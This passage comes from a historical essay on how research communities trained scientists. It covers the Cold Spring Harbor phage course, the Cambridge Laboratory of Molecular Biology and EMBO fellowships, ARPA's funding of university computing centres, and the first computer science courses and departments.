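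Students could move quickly from the course to the phage meeting. Raymonde Dumont, from the University of Ghent, took the bacterial genetics course in July 1970 and the phage course in August. A week after the phage course ended on 20 August, Dumont was the first-named author of a paper at the meeting, according to the programme printed by Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Dumont's group in Ghent must have begun that work before the summer, so the course did not produce the paper, but it did bring a researcher from a distant laboratory to the same place as most of the people who would want to read the paper.

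For years these gatherings served many of the functions of a professional society. Watson saw little enthusiasm for founding one, partly because molecular biologists could count on seeing most of their friends at the symposium, and those who missed it could go to the phage meeting or lecture to the course. This became harder as the field grew. The phage meetings had drawn fewer than 100 people until a few years before 1969. In 1969 they filled a 280-seat hall, even though the organisers had split the programme in two and extended it to a week. Watson estimated that there were by then more than 2,500 molecular biologists in the world, too many for the field to rely on friendships to stay connected.

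### What the group left out

A strong leader and a shared set of materials also narrowed what the group studied. Watson remembered that in seminars at Caltech in 1949, Delbrück insisted that results fit "some form of pretty hypothesis". This was good discipline for people who might otherwise have just collected measurements, but it could also make an untidy subject seem not worth studying.

The clearest example is lysogeny, in which a phage does not kill its host at once but lies dormant in it, and the bacterium passes the phage on to its descendants. The seven treaty phages all kill their hosts, so researchers who kept to them would not encounter it. Arun (2024) reports in *William C. Summers, The American Phage Group*, a review of a recent history of the group, that its members excluded lysogeny because it interfered with their agenda for molecular biology.

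Scientists in Paris studied lysogeny instead. André Lwoff of the Pasteur Institute had met the group in 1946 and enjoyed its company, but he never took the phage course. He began to work on lysogeny in about 1949, and that research later contributed to Jacob and Monod's work on gene regulation. Many of the American group also spent time in Paris, so molecular biology as a whole did not lose the subject, but it was lucky that a good laboratory had stayed outside the treaty.

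Biochemists had a similar complaint. Delbrück's followers became known as the "informational school" because they concentrated on how organisms pass on hereditary information and often left the chemistry for later. Lark described Adams as belonging to two worlds, the phage course and an "enzyme club" of biochemists. Adams already thought genes were made of DNA, because of the chemical evidence Oswald Avery and two colleagues had published in 1944. The phage group's own famous demonstration, by Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase, did not come until 1952. The delay suggests that the group could have learned more from biochemistry, although some biochemists also doubted Avery's evidence.

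The objection applies better to the group's early research than to the course. Delbrück had invited biochemists from the start, and Adams was close to being one himself. By 1968 the instructors were teaching biochemical techniques and working mainly with lambda, a phage that can lie dormant and was not one of the seven in the treaty. They did research elsewhere for the rest of the year, and had evidently changed the course material as their own research problems changed.

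### How the course ended

The course had survived several threats by then. Delbrück stopped being the main teacher after three years, and others took over. In 1963 the laboratory was badly in debt and most of its buildings were in disrepair, but the classes continued. The students were as good as ever when Watson had his doubts in 1968.

Watson asked in the 1968 report whether the summer courses were still worthwhile or whether the laboratory should move in "a more avant-garde direction". He thought Cold Spring Harbor should anticipate the future of biology, which he expected to lie in the cells of animals and other higher organisms. He kept the phage course but replaced a single course on animal cells and their viruses with three.

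In 1969 Watson was worried about equipment. The instructors still taught in the old Davenport laboratory, and many experiments needed machines in other buildings. He warned that the phage course and its companion in bacterial genetics would have "much much less impact" without better facilities, and he planned an extension that would roughly double the space. A year later he had dropped the plan, and he had no money for a new building. The laboratory was turning away good applicants to the animal cell courses. It also had to find 30 to 35 more beds for the following summer because of a new neurobiology grant.

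The last phage course ended in August 1970, and the laboratory decided that winter not to hold another. Watson wrote in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Annual Report 1971* (1971) that phages were still interesting, but universities throughout the world now taught phage work, so nobody needed to come to Cold Spring Harbor to learn it. This is a plausible reason for dropping the phage course rather than another one. The shortage of space and beds, which he had complained about for three years, probably helps explain why a course had to be dropped.

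He replaced it with a course on "Molecular Cytogenetics", the study of chromosomes at the molecular level, which Charles Thomas organised in August 1971. The phage course had begun by teaching a subject that universities had not yet taken up. The new course also filled a gap, because biology departments had largely stopped teaching the older microscope work on chromosomes, and many young molecular biologists had never learned even the basic facts about how plant and animal chromosomes behave.

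The courses' methods also spread through laboratory manuals. Watson had noticed that most summer students either taught already or soon would, so he began to publish manuals based on the courses. These could help former students teach their own classes, although a manual is no substitute for an instructor who watches students work. The first bacterial genetics manual, by Jeffrey Miller, was meant to have 12 experiments and grew to 63. Maloy (2024), in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, credits such manuals with extending the influence of the courses well beyond the people who attended.

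The laboratory kept revising its courses. After gene cloning changed the field in the mid-1970s, the laboratory offered a course in Advanced Bacterial Genetics. According to *Ten Years of the Synthetic Biology Summer Course*, it now runs 30 advanced courses, still led by visiting professors. It added synthetic biology in 2013, after one of its executives recruited the first instructors at a social gathering during a conference in China.

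## The Cambridge Laboratory of Molecular Biology and EMBO

The Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, is a permanent research institute that the British government funds through its Medical Research Council. Pelham (2013), in *Building for the future*, counted 13 Nobel laureates among its scientists. Unlike a summer course, the laboratory could give trainees a salary, good critics and years to work on their own problems.

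Scientists in smaller European laboratories had fewer such chances. In 1964 leading molecular biologists founded the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), which paid researchers to visit one another's laboratories and ran courses in new techniques.

### From four researchers to an institute

The laboratory grew out of a lunch at a London club in 1947 (Connor 2002, *Inside the Nobel Prize factory*). The physicist Lawrence Bragg wanted a unit to study the molecular structure of living things, and Edward Mellanby, head of the Medical Research Council, agreed to fund one. The unit's founding members, Max Perutz and John Kendrew, worked in the Cavendish Laboratory, the university's physics department. They used X-ray crystallography, which determines how the atoms in a molecule are arranged from the pattern its crystals make when they scatter X-rays.

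Francis Crick joined Perutz's unit in 1949 as a doctoral student. According to *Francis Crick, cross-worlds influencer*, the unit then had four researchers, including him. In 1957 he was helping to negotiate the terms of a much larger laboratory, which opened in 1962 and brought Perutz's unit together with groups under Fred Sanger and Aaron Klug. Crick ran one of its divisions with Sydney Brenner. In 2013 the laboratory was moving into a building twice the size of its first.

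Students less famous than Crick also went on to supervise others. *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource* reports that Perutz and Dorothy Hodgkin each trained many crystallographers who set up laboratories around the world. Hodgkin worked at Oxford University, so a separate institute was not the only place where a good crystallographer could train others.

### How the laboratory worked

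The council funded the Cambridge laboratory as a whole, whereas university scientists often depend on grants for particular projects. Pelham, the laboratory's director in 2013, put the council's share of the funding at over 80 per cent. The money came in five-year blocks, and the block for 2012 to 2017 was worth almost £170 million. Groups had no rigid budgets, so the director and the heads of divisions could move money as the science changed. The council decided on future funding by reviewing the whole laboratory, which gave groups a reason to want each other to do well and to help each other's students.

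The scientists shared most of their equipment too. Perutz insisted on this from the start, and when money for the 1962 building ran short, he suggested leaving the locks off the doors to save some. He also set up a canteen, which his wife Gisela managed, so that people would exchange ideas every day. He wrote that he had learned that "laboratories often fail because their scientists never talk to each other".

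Other institutes can easily copy a canteen, but a canteen alone may not get staff to mix. At the National Institute for Medical Research in London, another Medical Research Council institute, scientists, junior technicians, senior technicians and women of all ranks once ate in separate rooms. *Keeping the culture alive* reports that Peter Medawar replaced these with one dining area, but secretaries and technicians still sat with their own friends. In Cambridge, people also needed one another's machines and advice, which probably gave them more to talk about at lunch.

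Groups were small, usually three to five researchers in 2002, when some American groups had 20 or 30. Pelham told Connor that people in a large group tend to think along the same lines. A leader supervising four people can also follow each one's experiments closely. Pelham called the laboratory's style hands-on, and the planners of the new building put the group leaders' offices close to the benches to suit it.

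Criticism also came from outside the group. Pelham remembered that when he was a young group leader, the laboratory's "intimidating intellectuals" were easy to approach and "took an alarmingly close interest" in his work. Greg Winter, another young scientist, had developed a way to engineer proteins and was using it on enzymes. When he came up for a permanent post in the 1980s, Sanger suggested that he would fit into the division better if he tried antibodies. Winter went on to make mouse-derived antibodies more like human ones, which made them far more useful as medicines. Sanger's suggestion showed research taste of a kind that a course probably couldn't teach.

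Long-term funding also let researchers change direction. Brenner wrote to Perutz in 1963 that he wanted to move from bacteria and phages to animals, according to *The Bermuda Triangle*. By 1965 he had settled on *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a small, fast-growing worm that is easy to keep. A three-year grant awarded in 1963 would have ended about a year later, but Brenner spent the rest of the decade building a research programme on the worm's genetics and physiology. The worm became a model system for many other laboratories, and in 2002 Brenner shared a Nobel Prize with John Sulston and Robert Horvitz, who had also worked on it in Cambridge.

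### What the 2024 study found

Luka Gebel, Chander Velu and Antonio Vidal-Puig studied how the laboratory's management contributed to its success, and published their analysis in *Nature* in 2024. They used its archive, including records of management and board meetings, and interviewed key managers and outside collaborators. King's College London's *A management strategy for scientific breakthrough* (2024) lists five practices that they identified:

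- The laboratory reviews projects every five years and may end them.
- Teams are small and share resources.
- Managers judge a team partly by whether others in the institute take up its tools, as well as by its papers.
- The laboratory promotes its own people, although many think this makes an institution inbred.
- Researchers can get permanent posts without meeting strict publication targets.

Their main finding was that such practices worked together. *Study explores the strategy behind one of the world's most successful labs*, from Velu's Cambridge institute, IfM, explains that research groups make their own decisions about scientific resources, while an executive committee pays for major new technology. Managers give priority to equipment that several groups want. Better instruments then let scientists ask new questions, some of which require still better instruments.

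The five-year reviews gave people longer than Warren Weaver's Rockefeller grants, which usually lasted three years, even though King's College London calls the reviews a "fail fast" approach. Pelham also describes goals that took the laboratory more than 20 years. The laboratory seems to have given people a long time and then examined closely what they had done with it.

The *Nature* article goes too far when it says of the laboratory's successes, "None of these discoveries was serendipitous" (quoted in Cambridge Judge Business School's *How Cambridge collaboration spurs breakthroughs*, 2024). Pelham thought that some of the greatest discoveries come from unexpected angles, and that flexible funding helped the laboratory exploit luck. Klug told Connor that much of the time "we were just exploring". Both men's views fit the article's milder claim that good organisation made discoveries more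 likely.

Even the milder claim is hard to prove from one laboratory. Archives and interviews can establish what the rules were, how managers applied them and what people thought of them, but not how the same scientists would have done under other rules. The research began as a paper that Vidal-Puig wrote for an executive business degree about a laboratory already famous for its prizes, so the case was selected on success from the start. A better test would compare the laboratory with other institutes that had secure funding for as long, including those that achieved little.

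The founders' talent is an obvious alternative explanation. Sanger won his first Nobel Prize in 1958, four years before the new laboratory opened. Crick, Watson, Perutz and Kendrew won theirs in 1962 for work done before the move. The new laboratory's organisation cannot explain any of these five prizes, though some of its habits may go back to the earlier unit. Scientists this good also attract good students, whatever the rules about equipment. Nobel Prizes are also a poor measure of training, because they leave out nearly everyone who worked there.

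The evidence that the institute lasted is better. The small groups, shared equipment and central budget survived under several directors after Perutz, and the new building has a rooftop restaurant like the old one. But the laboratory has never operated without its first funder. Pelham worried in 2013 that governments wanting quick, measurable returns would stop paying for this kind of science.

### What European institutes had in common

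Historians have also studied molecular biology in other European cities, which helps show what was special about Cambridge. Rheinberger draws on several local histories, including Soraya de Chadarevian's of Cambridge and Bruno Strasser's of Geneva. De Chadarevian and Strasser described the field in postwar Europe as "glocal", meaning that international exchange changed the local centres without making them alike.

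The centres mixed physicists, chemists and biologists, exchanged visitors, and often worked on the same few organisms. Many were outside the universities and were funded by central state agencies, as Cassata (2026) notes in *Between CERN and Cold Spring Harbor*. Their skills differed more. Cambridge was strong in protein crystallography, one of the Geneva groups had formed around electron microscopy, and the Pasteur Institute in Paris kept its own approach to bacterial genetics while drawing on American people and materials.

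Independence from universities and steady government funding may have been necessary for Cambridge's success, but they cannot explain why it won more prizes than other institutes that had both. Local differences between the institutes might explain it, but there are too few institutes to tell which differences mattered. Because of these differences, young scientists often had to go abroad to learn a second method, as Weaver's fellows had before them.

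### EMBO's fellowships and courses

EMBO made such journeys easier. Its founders, whom Cassata describes as a self-appointed elite, came from Western Europe and Israel, and Kendrew was the driving force. They argued that molecular biology crossed disciplines and needed outside money to overcome resistance from conservative universities. They also feared that Europe's best young biologists would leave for the United States and stay there. They took Cold Spring Harbor as a model for fellowships and courses. They also wanted a central laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics near Geneva, but the fellowships and courses came first.

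EMBO's first money came from a private foundation, as it had for Weaver's physicists and chemists. In 1965 the Volkswagen Foundation gave DM 2,748,000 (about €6 million in 2023 money, according to EMBO's *The Volkswagen Foundation*), which covered the first five years of fellowships. EMBO reports that the first awards, in 1966, went to 30 people, 21 for short visits and nine for longer stays.

EMBO's *Fellowships Programme* explains that the two kinds of fellowship met different needs. A short-term fellowship paid for travel and living costs for up to three months, and the committee decided on applications very quickly. Scientists from small institutions often used these fellowships to work with complex equipment at larger institutions. A long-term fellowship lasted up to two years and followed the American postdoctoral model, so someone with a new doctorate could do substantial research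 in a leading laboratory. Where possible, a committee member interviewed the applicants. EMBO also paid senior scientists to visit other laboratories, and in 1966 it opened these awards to people of any rank who had new skills to share.

The German biologist Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard, who won a Nobel Prize in 1995, went to Basel on an EMBO fellowship in 1975. She later said that EMBO had supported her when she was "getting little help from elsewhere", according to CORDIS's *Celebrating 40 years of scientific excellence*. Like Delbrück's letter to Weaver, this is weak evidence by itself, but it suggests that a second source of money can matter a great deal to someone local institutions have overlooked.

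The programme later grew much larger and more competitive. In 2015 EMBO received 1,549 applications for long-term fellowships and awarded 252, about one in six, according to CORDIS's *The EMBO Fellowship Programme*.

EMBO ran its first three courses and its first workshop in 1966 too. According to EMBO's *Courses and Workshops Materials* (2025), the courses gave laboratory training in new techniques, and the workshops were informal meetings about new discoveries. Scientists organised them in their own laboratories and institutes, so the subjects could change from year to year. The list for 1982 has 22 courses, two of them cancelled, on subjects such as DNA sequencing, cloning plant genes and making antibodies.

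Some of the teachers had helped invent the techniques they taught. Erwin Neher, who had developed a way to record the current through a single channel in a cell membrane, helped run a 1982 course on such channels. A year later Jacques Dubochet helped run one on the electron microscopy of frozen specimens, a technique he was still developing. Both later won Nobel Prizes for these methods. Students could learn a technique from its inventors when most laboratories still had nobody who could use it. By 2024 EMBO was funding more than 80 meetings a year, with over 12,000 participants, according to its *Scientific exchange and training since 1966* (2024).

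EMBO also replaced its first funder, which the Cambridge laboratory has never had to do. Its leaders began looking for new money while they still had several years of Volkswagen funding. They negotiated with European governments, which in 1969 set up the European Molecular Biology Conference to pay for the fellowships and courses. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts how EMBO had to persuade the governments twice in the 1970s to renew their support.

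### Selling training to governments

The central laboratory took longer, partly because its supporters disagreed about whether it was mainly for training or for sharing equipment. In 1967 François Jacob of the Pasteur Institute wanted a place where young Europeans with different skills could learn together. The German chemist Manfred Eigen also valued the exchange of ideas, but thought it would be hard to persuade governments to pay for that alone, so he preferred to stress large instruments that no single country could justify buying.

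British officials objected that EMBO's programmes would take resources from universities and divide European scientists by discipline. The physicist Victor Weisskopf replied that CERN had been the "best breeding spot for professors" at national institutions. He was not a neutral judge, having recently been CERN's director, and the comparison with biology was imperfect because CERN trained physicists on machines that only it owned. Eigen's survey suggested that a European laboratory would also be hard to staff. All 20 German scientists he asked thought it would meet a real need, but they already had good posts and none would commit to working there full time.

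In 1974, ten countries signed the treaty for the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg. In Kendrew's early plan, only 10 to 15 per cent of its scientists would have permanent or long-term posts. The rest would come for a few years and then take what they had learned back home. Kendrew had spent his career at Cambridge, which had done well by keeping many of its best people, but he wanted the European laboratory to work differently.

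## ARPA's university computing centres

In the early 1960s most university departments could not afford a computer powerful enough for research, so computer scientists had even more reason than molecular biologists to gather around shared equipment. In the United States much of the money came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Defense Department. The government had created ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, to keep foreign technology from surprising the country again. In 1962 ARPA opened an office for computing research, which gave large, long-running grants to a handful of universities over the next decade.

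The office's first director, J. C. R. Licklider, was a psychologist who had studied hearing before he took up computers. In a 1960 paper he described how a person and a computer might work as partners. He wanted people to sit at a keyboard and get an answer at once, which is called interactive computing. Ordinary practice was very different. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Robert (Bob) W. Taylor* (2008), Robert Taylor, who later ran the office, recalled that when he was a psychology student in Texas, the university's computing centre told him to punch his data into cards, hand them to an operator and come back later for a printout. He refused and used a desk calculator instead.

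The official purpose was to improve military command and control. According to the National Research Council's *The Organization of Federal Support* (1999), ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, expected fundamental research to help with this eventually. He spent most of his time on missile defence and largely left Licklider alone.

### How the office chose people

The office's budget grew from $9 million in 1962 to $23 million in 1970. Within two years of the office's opening, ARPA was spending more on computer science research than all other federal agencies combined, according to the National Academies' *Federal Support for Research Infrastructure*. ARPA did not send proposals to outside reviewers. Once a programme manager had convinced the head of the office and the director of ARPA, the researchers could start. Taylor headed the office himself, so he had to convince only the director, Charles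 Herzfeld. In February 1966 he asked Herzfeld for a network to link the computers at different sites, and Herzfeld took $1 million from another programme to pay for it.

Managers could work like this because they knew the field. Most were academics who came for about two years, and each head of the office chose the next. Licklider picked Ivan Sutherland, whom he had met when Sutherland was a graduate student at MIT, and Taylor followed Sutherland. They looked for able groups and let them work out most of the details, because good research, Sutherland said, "comes from the researchers themselves". Taylor thought individuals could find money elsewhere, and he could not remember ever funding one person's work. The Office of Naval Research often found researchers first and gave them small contracts, which ARPA later followed with much larger ones.

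Licklider sometimes directed the work of the people he chose. Douglas Engelbart, who went on to invent the mouse, wanted to build an interactive workstation around his own computer in northern California. Licklider asked him to connect a display to a shared computer near Los Angeles instead, and Engelbart remembered the first year as very unproductive.

The method also favoured people the managers already knew. When companies bid to build Taylor's network, the evaluators ranked another firm first, but Taylor chose Bolt, Beranek and Newman, where Licklider had once worked. He thought its staff would get on with the universities because many had come from the same laboratories. He may well have been right, since the network worked, but an outsider with a better proposal would have had nobody to appeal to. Taylor believed that nobody should hold so much money and power for long.

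### Machines and students on the same grant

Licklider chose MIT for Project MAC because researchers there were already studying many kinds of computing. They included designers of programming languages and an artificial intelligence group, whose field later contributed to cognitive science. The project began in 1963 and had received $25 million by 1970. Its main task was to build a time-sharing system, in which a computer switches between users' programs so quickly that each user seems to have the whole machine.

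Sharing made economic sense because, by a rule of thumb called Grosch's law, a large computer's power rose with the square of its cost. Suppose ten research groups can each afford a small computer with one unit of power. Together they can buy a machine at ten times the price with 10² = 100 units, which gives each group ten units even when all of them use it at once. The real gain was smaller because switching between users took up some of the machine's time.

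ARPA's grants paid for students as well as machines. The National Research Council considers the length of the contracts critical for graduate students, who could count on support until they finished their doctorates. A student with four or five years of support can help to build a large system, find out what is wrong with it and try again, while one whose money might run out in a year has good reason to choose a safe, small problem.

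Students also used what they and their colleagues built. MIT's first time-sharing system had 24 terminals around the campus in 1964 and eventually 160, though only 30 people could use it at once. Users could write and correct programs at the terminal, so they would quickly have noticed a fault, and some knew how to fix it. The National Research Council traces the idea of the spreadsheet to two students who worked on the project.

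Taylor noticed that each time-sharing system created a community, because people came across one another's programs and data on the machine. This probably made some tacit knowledge easier to pass on. A student who found an expert's program could run it, read it and change a line to see what happened. But students couldn't learn from the program why the expert had chosen that problem, so they still needed someone to ask.

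Bell Laboratories joined the work on Multics, MIT's second system, in 1965 but withdrew in 1969, when a commercial product still seemed years away. Two Bell researchers, Kenneth Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, had become frustrated with how complicated Multics was, and they wrote Unix, a much simpler system that spread widely among researchers. They were employees, not students, but their case suggests that people can develop research taste by working closely on a system they come to dislike.

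### Meetings, and a network between the sites

Every year the office brought its contractors together to present their results and argue about them. Managers learned what was going well, and researchers got to know people at other sites working on related problems. Some contractors brought written proposals for new lines of work. *Control and Monitoring Systems Using Packet Technology* (Heart and Sher, 1975), written for a meeting in San Diego in March 1975, suggested a new use for the way Taylor's network sent data.

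The office also held conferences for graduate students only, where a student at Utah could meet the people at MIT and Stanford who would be colleagues and competitors for the next thirty years. The National Research Council believes that these conferences built a longer-lasting research community. That seems likely, though, as with the phage course, there is no comparison group. The conferences served some of the same purposes as the phage meetings, but presumably only students in ARPA-funded departments could attend.

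Taylor wanted the network, called the ARPANET, to connect the communities he had seen form around single machines. It linked four sites in 1970 and 23 a year later. Some of the contractors he asked to join were unenthusiastic. Lawrence Roberts, the researcher at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory whom he wanted to run the project, turned the job down for most of 1966. Taylor then confirmed with Herzfeld that ARPA provided 51 per cent of the laboratory's money. Herzfeld telephoned the laboratory's director to say that it would be in the laboratory's interest, and Roberts's, for Roberts to take the job. Roberts accepted a few weeks later.

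Taylor liked to say that he had "blackmailed" Roberts "into fame". Roberts later said instead that he had wanted to build a network since 1962. If Taylor's version is right, it shows that a laboratory can hardly refuse a funder that pays half its bills, even when the funder has good judgement and the result is the forerunner of the internet.

### Computer graphics at the University of Utah

The University of Utah best shows what ARPA could do for a department that was not already famous. In the mid-1960s the university was setting up computer science and invited David Evans, who came from Salt Lake City, to return from Berkeley and lead it. When Evans asked ARPA for money, Taylor suggested that he build a centre of excellence in one subject, computer graphics, an approach ARPA had already used to fund materials science. Evans agreed and later recruited Sutherland, who as a student had written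 a pioneering program for drawing on a screen.

Several of Utah's students became well known. Alan Kay wrote an ARPA-supported doctoral thesis about a computer simple enough for non-specialists to use and cheap enough for them to own, then went to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where Taylor was recruiting. James Clark became a professor at Stanford and designed a chip for producing complex images. Henry Fuchs taught in Texas and then at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Sutherland also left Utah, and by the mid-1970s he chaired computer science at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) lists Utah, Caltech and Chapel Hill as universities that advanced computer graphics with federal money.

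Utah therefore did well on the first test of durable research capacity, because some of its students became supervisors elsewhere. But these are only the students people remember, and Evans and Sutherland might have attracted good students with less money.

ARPA did little to help most of its former students. A new professor at a university without an ARPA contract usually could not afford to continue the same kind of research. The National Research Council thinks this had an unintended benefit, because graduates who could not make a career inside the ARPA centres took the centres' methods elsewhere and applied them to civilian problems. Some went into industry, which helped to spread the methods but did less to create new supervisors.

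### Whether ARPA made the leading departments

In a 1990 tribute to Licklider, Taylor argued that Licklider's office had provided the research base for early graduate programmes at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, and that these had remained the strongest in the country. The dates support his argument. Licklider was funding groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie by 1963, before any of them had a computer science department. Stanford and Carnegie founded theirs in 1965, and MIT in 1968. A university that already had a computer, a research group and several years of funding could start a doctoral programme much more easily than one that had to find all three.

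The whole field grew enormously over the next thirty years. The figures below come from the National Academies and the National Research Council.

| | Mid-1960s | 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Departments awarding doctorates in the US and Canada | 6 (1965) | 148 |
| US graduate students in computer science | 257 (1966) | 11,500 |
| US doctorates awarded in the year | 19 (1966) | more than 900 |

These numbers are weak evidence of ARPA's own effect. By 1975, 56 departments already awarded doctorates, far more than ARPA ever supported on a large scale. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian agency for basic research, did more to spread computing across the country. It spent $66 million on university computing centres between 1958 and 1970, and another $12.3 million on training, curricula and computer-assisted teaching between 1968 and 1970. Companies were also hiring computer specialists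 as fast as universities could train them, which gave universities a reason to open departments regardless of who paid for the research.

Federal money did go disproportionately to the departments Taylor named. From 1985 to 1995, about 56 per cent of graduate students in computer science and electrical engineering at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley had federal support. The national figure rose from 14 to 20 per cent over roughly the same period. These figures cover every federal agency, not only ARPA, and date from twenty years after the first grants, when strong departments could have been winning grants because they were strong.

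The centres were already strong when ARPA began funding them. MIT had built Whirlwind, one of the first computers to respond to events as they happened, with more than $17 million from the Navy and the Air Force. MIT's first time-sharing system was running in 1961, two years before Project MAC, and its designers had worked under an NSF grant. Licklider chose MIT for what it could already do, so we cannot conclude from its later success that ARPA's money made the difference.

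Taylor's claim is more convincing as one about speed and scale. MIT would probably have had a leading department without ARPA, but it would have started later, with fewer students and a smaller machine. Utah is stronger evidence that the money could create a leading centre where there had been none, though only in one subject and with two unusually good recruits. The histories contain much less about universities that were as strong as MIT or Stanford in 1962 but received no large grant, so it is hard to tell how much the money mattered.

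This concentration put other universities at some disadvantage. Unlike NSF, ARPA did not have to spread its money around the country, and NSF had little to offer for research. In 1967 NSF's new computing office had $12.8 million, of which $11.3 million went on computing services for universities, leaving $1.5 million for everything else. By 1981 NSF was worried that departments were producing too few PhDs, partly because they could not afford large experimental projects, and it began a new programme to equip them. In the same period it paid for CSNET, a network for computer scientists without access to the ARPANET. CSNET linked more than 170 organisations by 1985.

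ARPA later found a way to share an expensive resource, chip production, more widely. From about 1980 researchers could send designs over the network to a service called MOSIS, which combined many of them into one production run. The chips came back in four to ten weeks, so a student could design and test one within a term. At first only ARPA's chip researchers and other defence contractors could use the service. NSF took over its administration in 1982 and opened it to others. By 1989 it had served researchers at more than 360 institutions, few of which could have afforded their own production line.

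### When the funder changed

Licklider's freedom depended on the Defense Department not asking for quick results. That began to change during the Vietnam War, when students protested against military research on campus and the war squeezed the research budget. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the military from funding research without a "direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function". The rule did not last long, and some managers got round it by describing the same projects differently, but the pressure behind it continued. By the early 1970s more than half of the office's budget went to work that the department classed as exploratory development rather than basic research.

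George Heilmeier, who came from industry and directed the agency from 1975 to 1977, pushed harder for applications. Licklider had returned to run the office for a second term, and in April 1975 he warned the heads of several university laboratories that Heilmeier wanted them to show that their artificial intelligence research was useful for real defence problems. Heilmeier also wanted other agencies to pay for more of the basic research. Licklider could not decide whether to oppose the change or go along with it and try to influence it.

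Heilmeier's agency also expected researchers to say in advance what they would achieve and when. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* describes a Stanford proposal that had excellent ideas but had to be completely restructured around milestones to meet the agency's requirements. Les Earnest, who had helped run Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, objected that "there's no way to schedule discoveries". Heilmeier had grounds for the demand, since ARPA had funded artificial intelligence for more than ten years and many defence officials could not name anything they had got from it. But milestones suit a project with a known method better than they suit a student who is still learning which problems can be solved.

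NSF made up part of the loss. Its computing office raised its spending on basic research from $4.1 million in 1971 to $9 million in 1973. Defense Department funding for mathematics and computer science fell to a twenty-year low in 1975, and by 1977 NSF was the largest federal funder of basic research in computer science. NSF also worked differently from ARPA. Its reviewers were good at judging a single professor's project but, in the National Research Council's view, less likely to support a large team building a system.

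The agency's money returned in the 1980s with more conditions. Its Strategic Computing Initiative, presented to Congress in 1983 as a $600 million plan, gave nearly half its funds to industry and set timetables for breakthroughs. Some artificial intelligence researchers later called the decade "years of distraction". From the mid-1980s the agency also had to hold competitions for its contracts, even in basic research. According to the National Academies' *Institutional Infrastructure of Academic CS&E*, this somewhat increased the number of institutions with funding, but established centres had more paperwork and had to define more precisely what they would deliver. Competition made funding fairer to outsiders but took away some of the freedom that had let Taylor start a graphics centre after one conversation.

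Newcomers still found it hard to win ARPA's support. Stanford professors who wanted to start a new line of research often lacked the necessary track record, so they used small sums from a group of 11 or 12 companies until they had built one.

The main centres survived all of this. Project MAC became MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, and Stanford and Berkeley did some of their most influential work on chip design with the agency's money in the early 1980s. The centres had outlasted Licklider and relied less heavily on a single office whose priorities could change, but they still depended on the US government, which in 1995 funded about 70 per cent of all university research in computer science.

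## The first computer science courses, departments and curricula

Before ARPA could fund doctoral students in computing, somebody had to work out what to teach them. Engineers in Philadelphia made the first serious attempt in 1946. At the time they had one large electronic computer and had already decided that its successor should work quite differently.

### The Moore School lectures

The engineers, at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering, had built the ENIAC, which the US Army wanted mainly to calculate the paths of artillery shells. They understood its shortcomings before they finished it, but had frozen the design to get a usable machine for the war. Its successor, the EDVAC, was to be a stored-program computer, one that keeps its instructions and data in the same memory.

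The school ran a summer course on such machines from 8 July to 31 August 1946. According to the University of Manchester's *The 1946 Moore School Lectures*, 28 people came by invitation from 20 organisations, and the organisers had begun planning only about two months ahead. Most days had one formal lecture in the morning and informal discussion in the afternoon. The 48 lectures covered numerical methods, ways of catching machine errors, instruction codes and several possible designs for the EDVAC. The ENIAC's staff gave extra lectures on that machine at the students' request.

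No stored-program computer existed yet, so the lecturers could not set exercises on one. They also disagreed about how to build its memory. One proposal was to send pulses of sound through tubes of mercury, and two others were to store electric charge in different kinds of vacuum tube. The students had to judge for themselves which would work, and most had enough experience to try.

Maurice Wilkes went home from the course to run the Mathematical Laboratory at the University of Cambridge. In a talk printed in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (1990), he recalled that he had money, did not need to submit a proposal or a budget, and was "the only one who knew anything about building computers". When the engineer Bill Renwick joined him in March 1947, Wilkes had to tell him what computers were.

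Wilkes wanted to build a computer, learn how to use it and then solve some problems with it, so he took the easy option wherever he could. He chose mercury memory because it was the only kind he felt he could go ahead with. He ran the machine at half the speed his colleagues elsewhere were attempting. He avoided building a counter by making the instruction for shifting digits more awkward. He later called that instruction "an absolute pest", but thought it had saved a few weeks.

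The machine, called the EDSAC, ran its first recorded program on 6 May 1949, less than three years after the lectures. According to the University of Cambridge, other researchers began using it in 1950. Their subjects included genetics, meteorology and X-ray crystallography. In 1953 Cambridge started a Diploma in Computer Science, which used the EDSAC for teaching. The University of Cambridge's *EDSAC Blue Plaque Event Commemorative Booklet* (2026) calls the diploma the first computer science course in the UK. By then Wilkes had students who had trained in the laboratory, and a machine on which others could practise.

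History of Information, a reference site, may be too generous in crediting the lectures with the widespread adoption of the EDVAC's design. John von Neumann had described the design in a report a year earlier, and Alan Turing had a detailed design of his own by the end of 1945. Freddie Williams, who with Tom Kilburn got one of the rival kinds of memory working, had visited the Moore School but did not take the course.

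Wilkes made such good use of the lectures partly because he had the knowledge, money and authority to start building at once. By contrast, the National Physical Laboratory, where Turing worked, had no electronics staff and spent the summer of 1946 looking for people to build his machine. Wilkes also heard the material long before most people could read it. The school published the first two volumes in late 1947 and the other two in June 1948, and six of the last 15 lectures left no record.

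### Departments without a settled subject

Purdue University set up the first computer science department in the United States in October 1962. Its head, Samuel Conte, began with five teachers, some of them part-time. According to Rice and Rosen's *History of the Department*, they could offer more than 20 courses a year. The department offered graduate courses and an introduction to programming for students from other departments, but no undergraduate degree. Purdue University's *Book, archival exhibit feature nation's first computer science department at Purdue* mentions that the teachers also published their own textbooks, because there were none to buy.

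Starting with graduate students let a small staff produce researchers quickly. Purdue awarded its first three master's degrees in 1964 and its first two doctorates in 1966, according to Purdue University's *Milestones and Principal Events from 1962-1996*. The department still belonged to a division with mathematics and statistics, and doctoral students in all three subjects shared a system of qualifying examinations.

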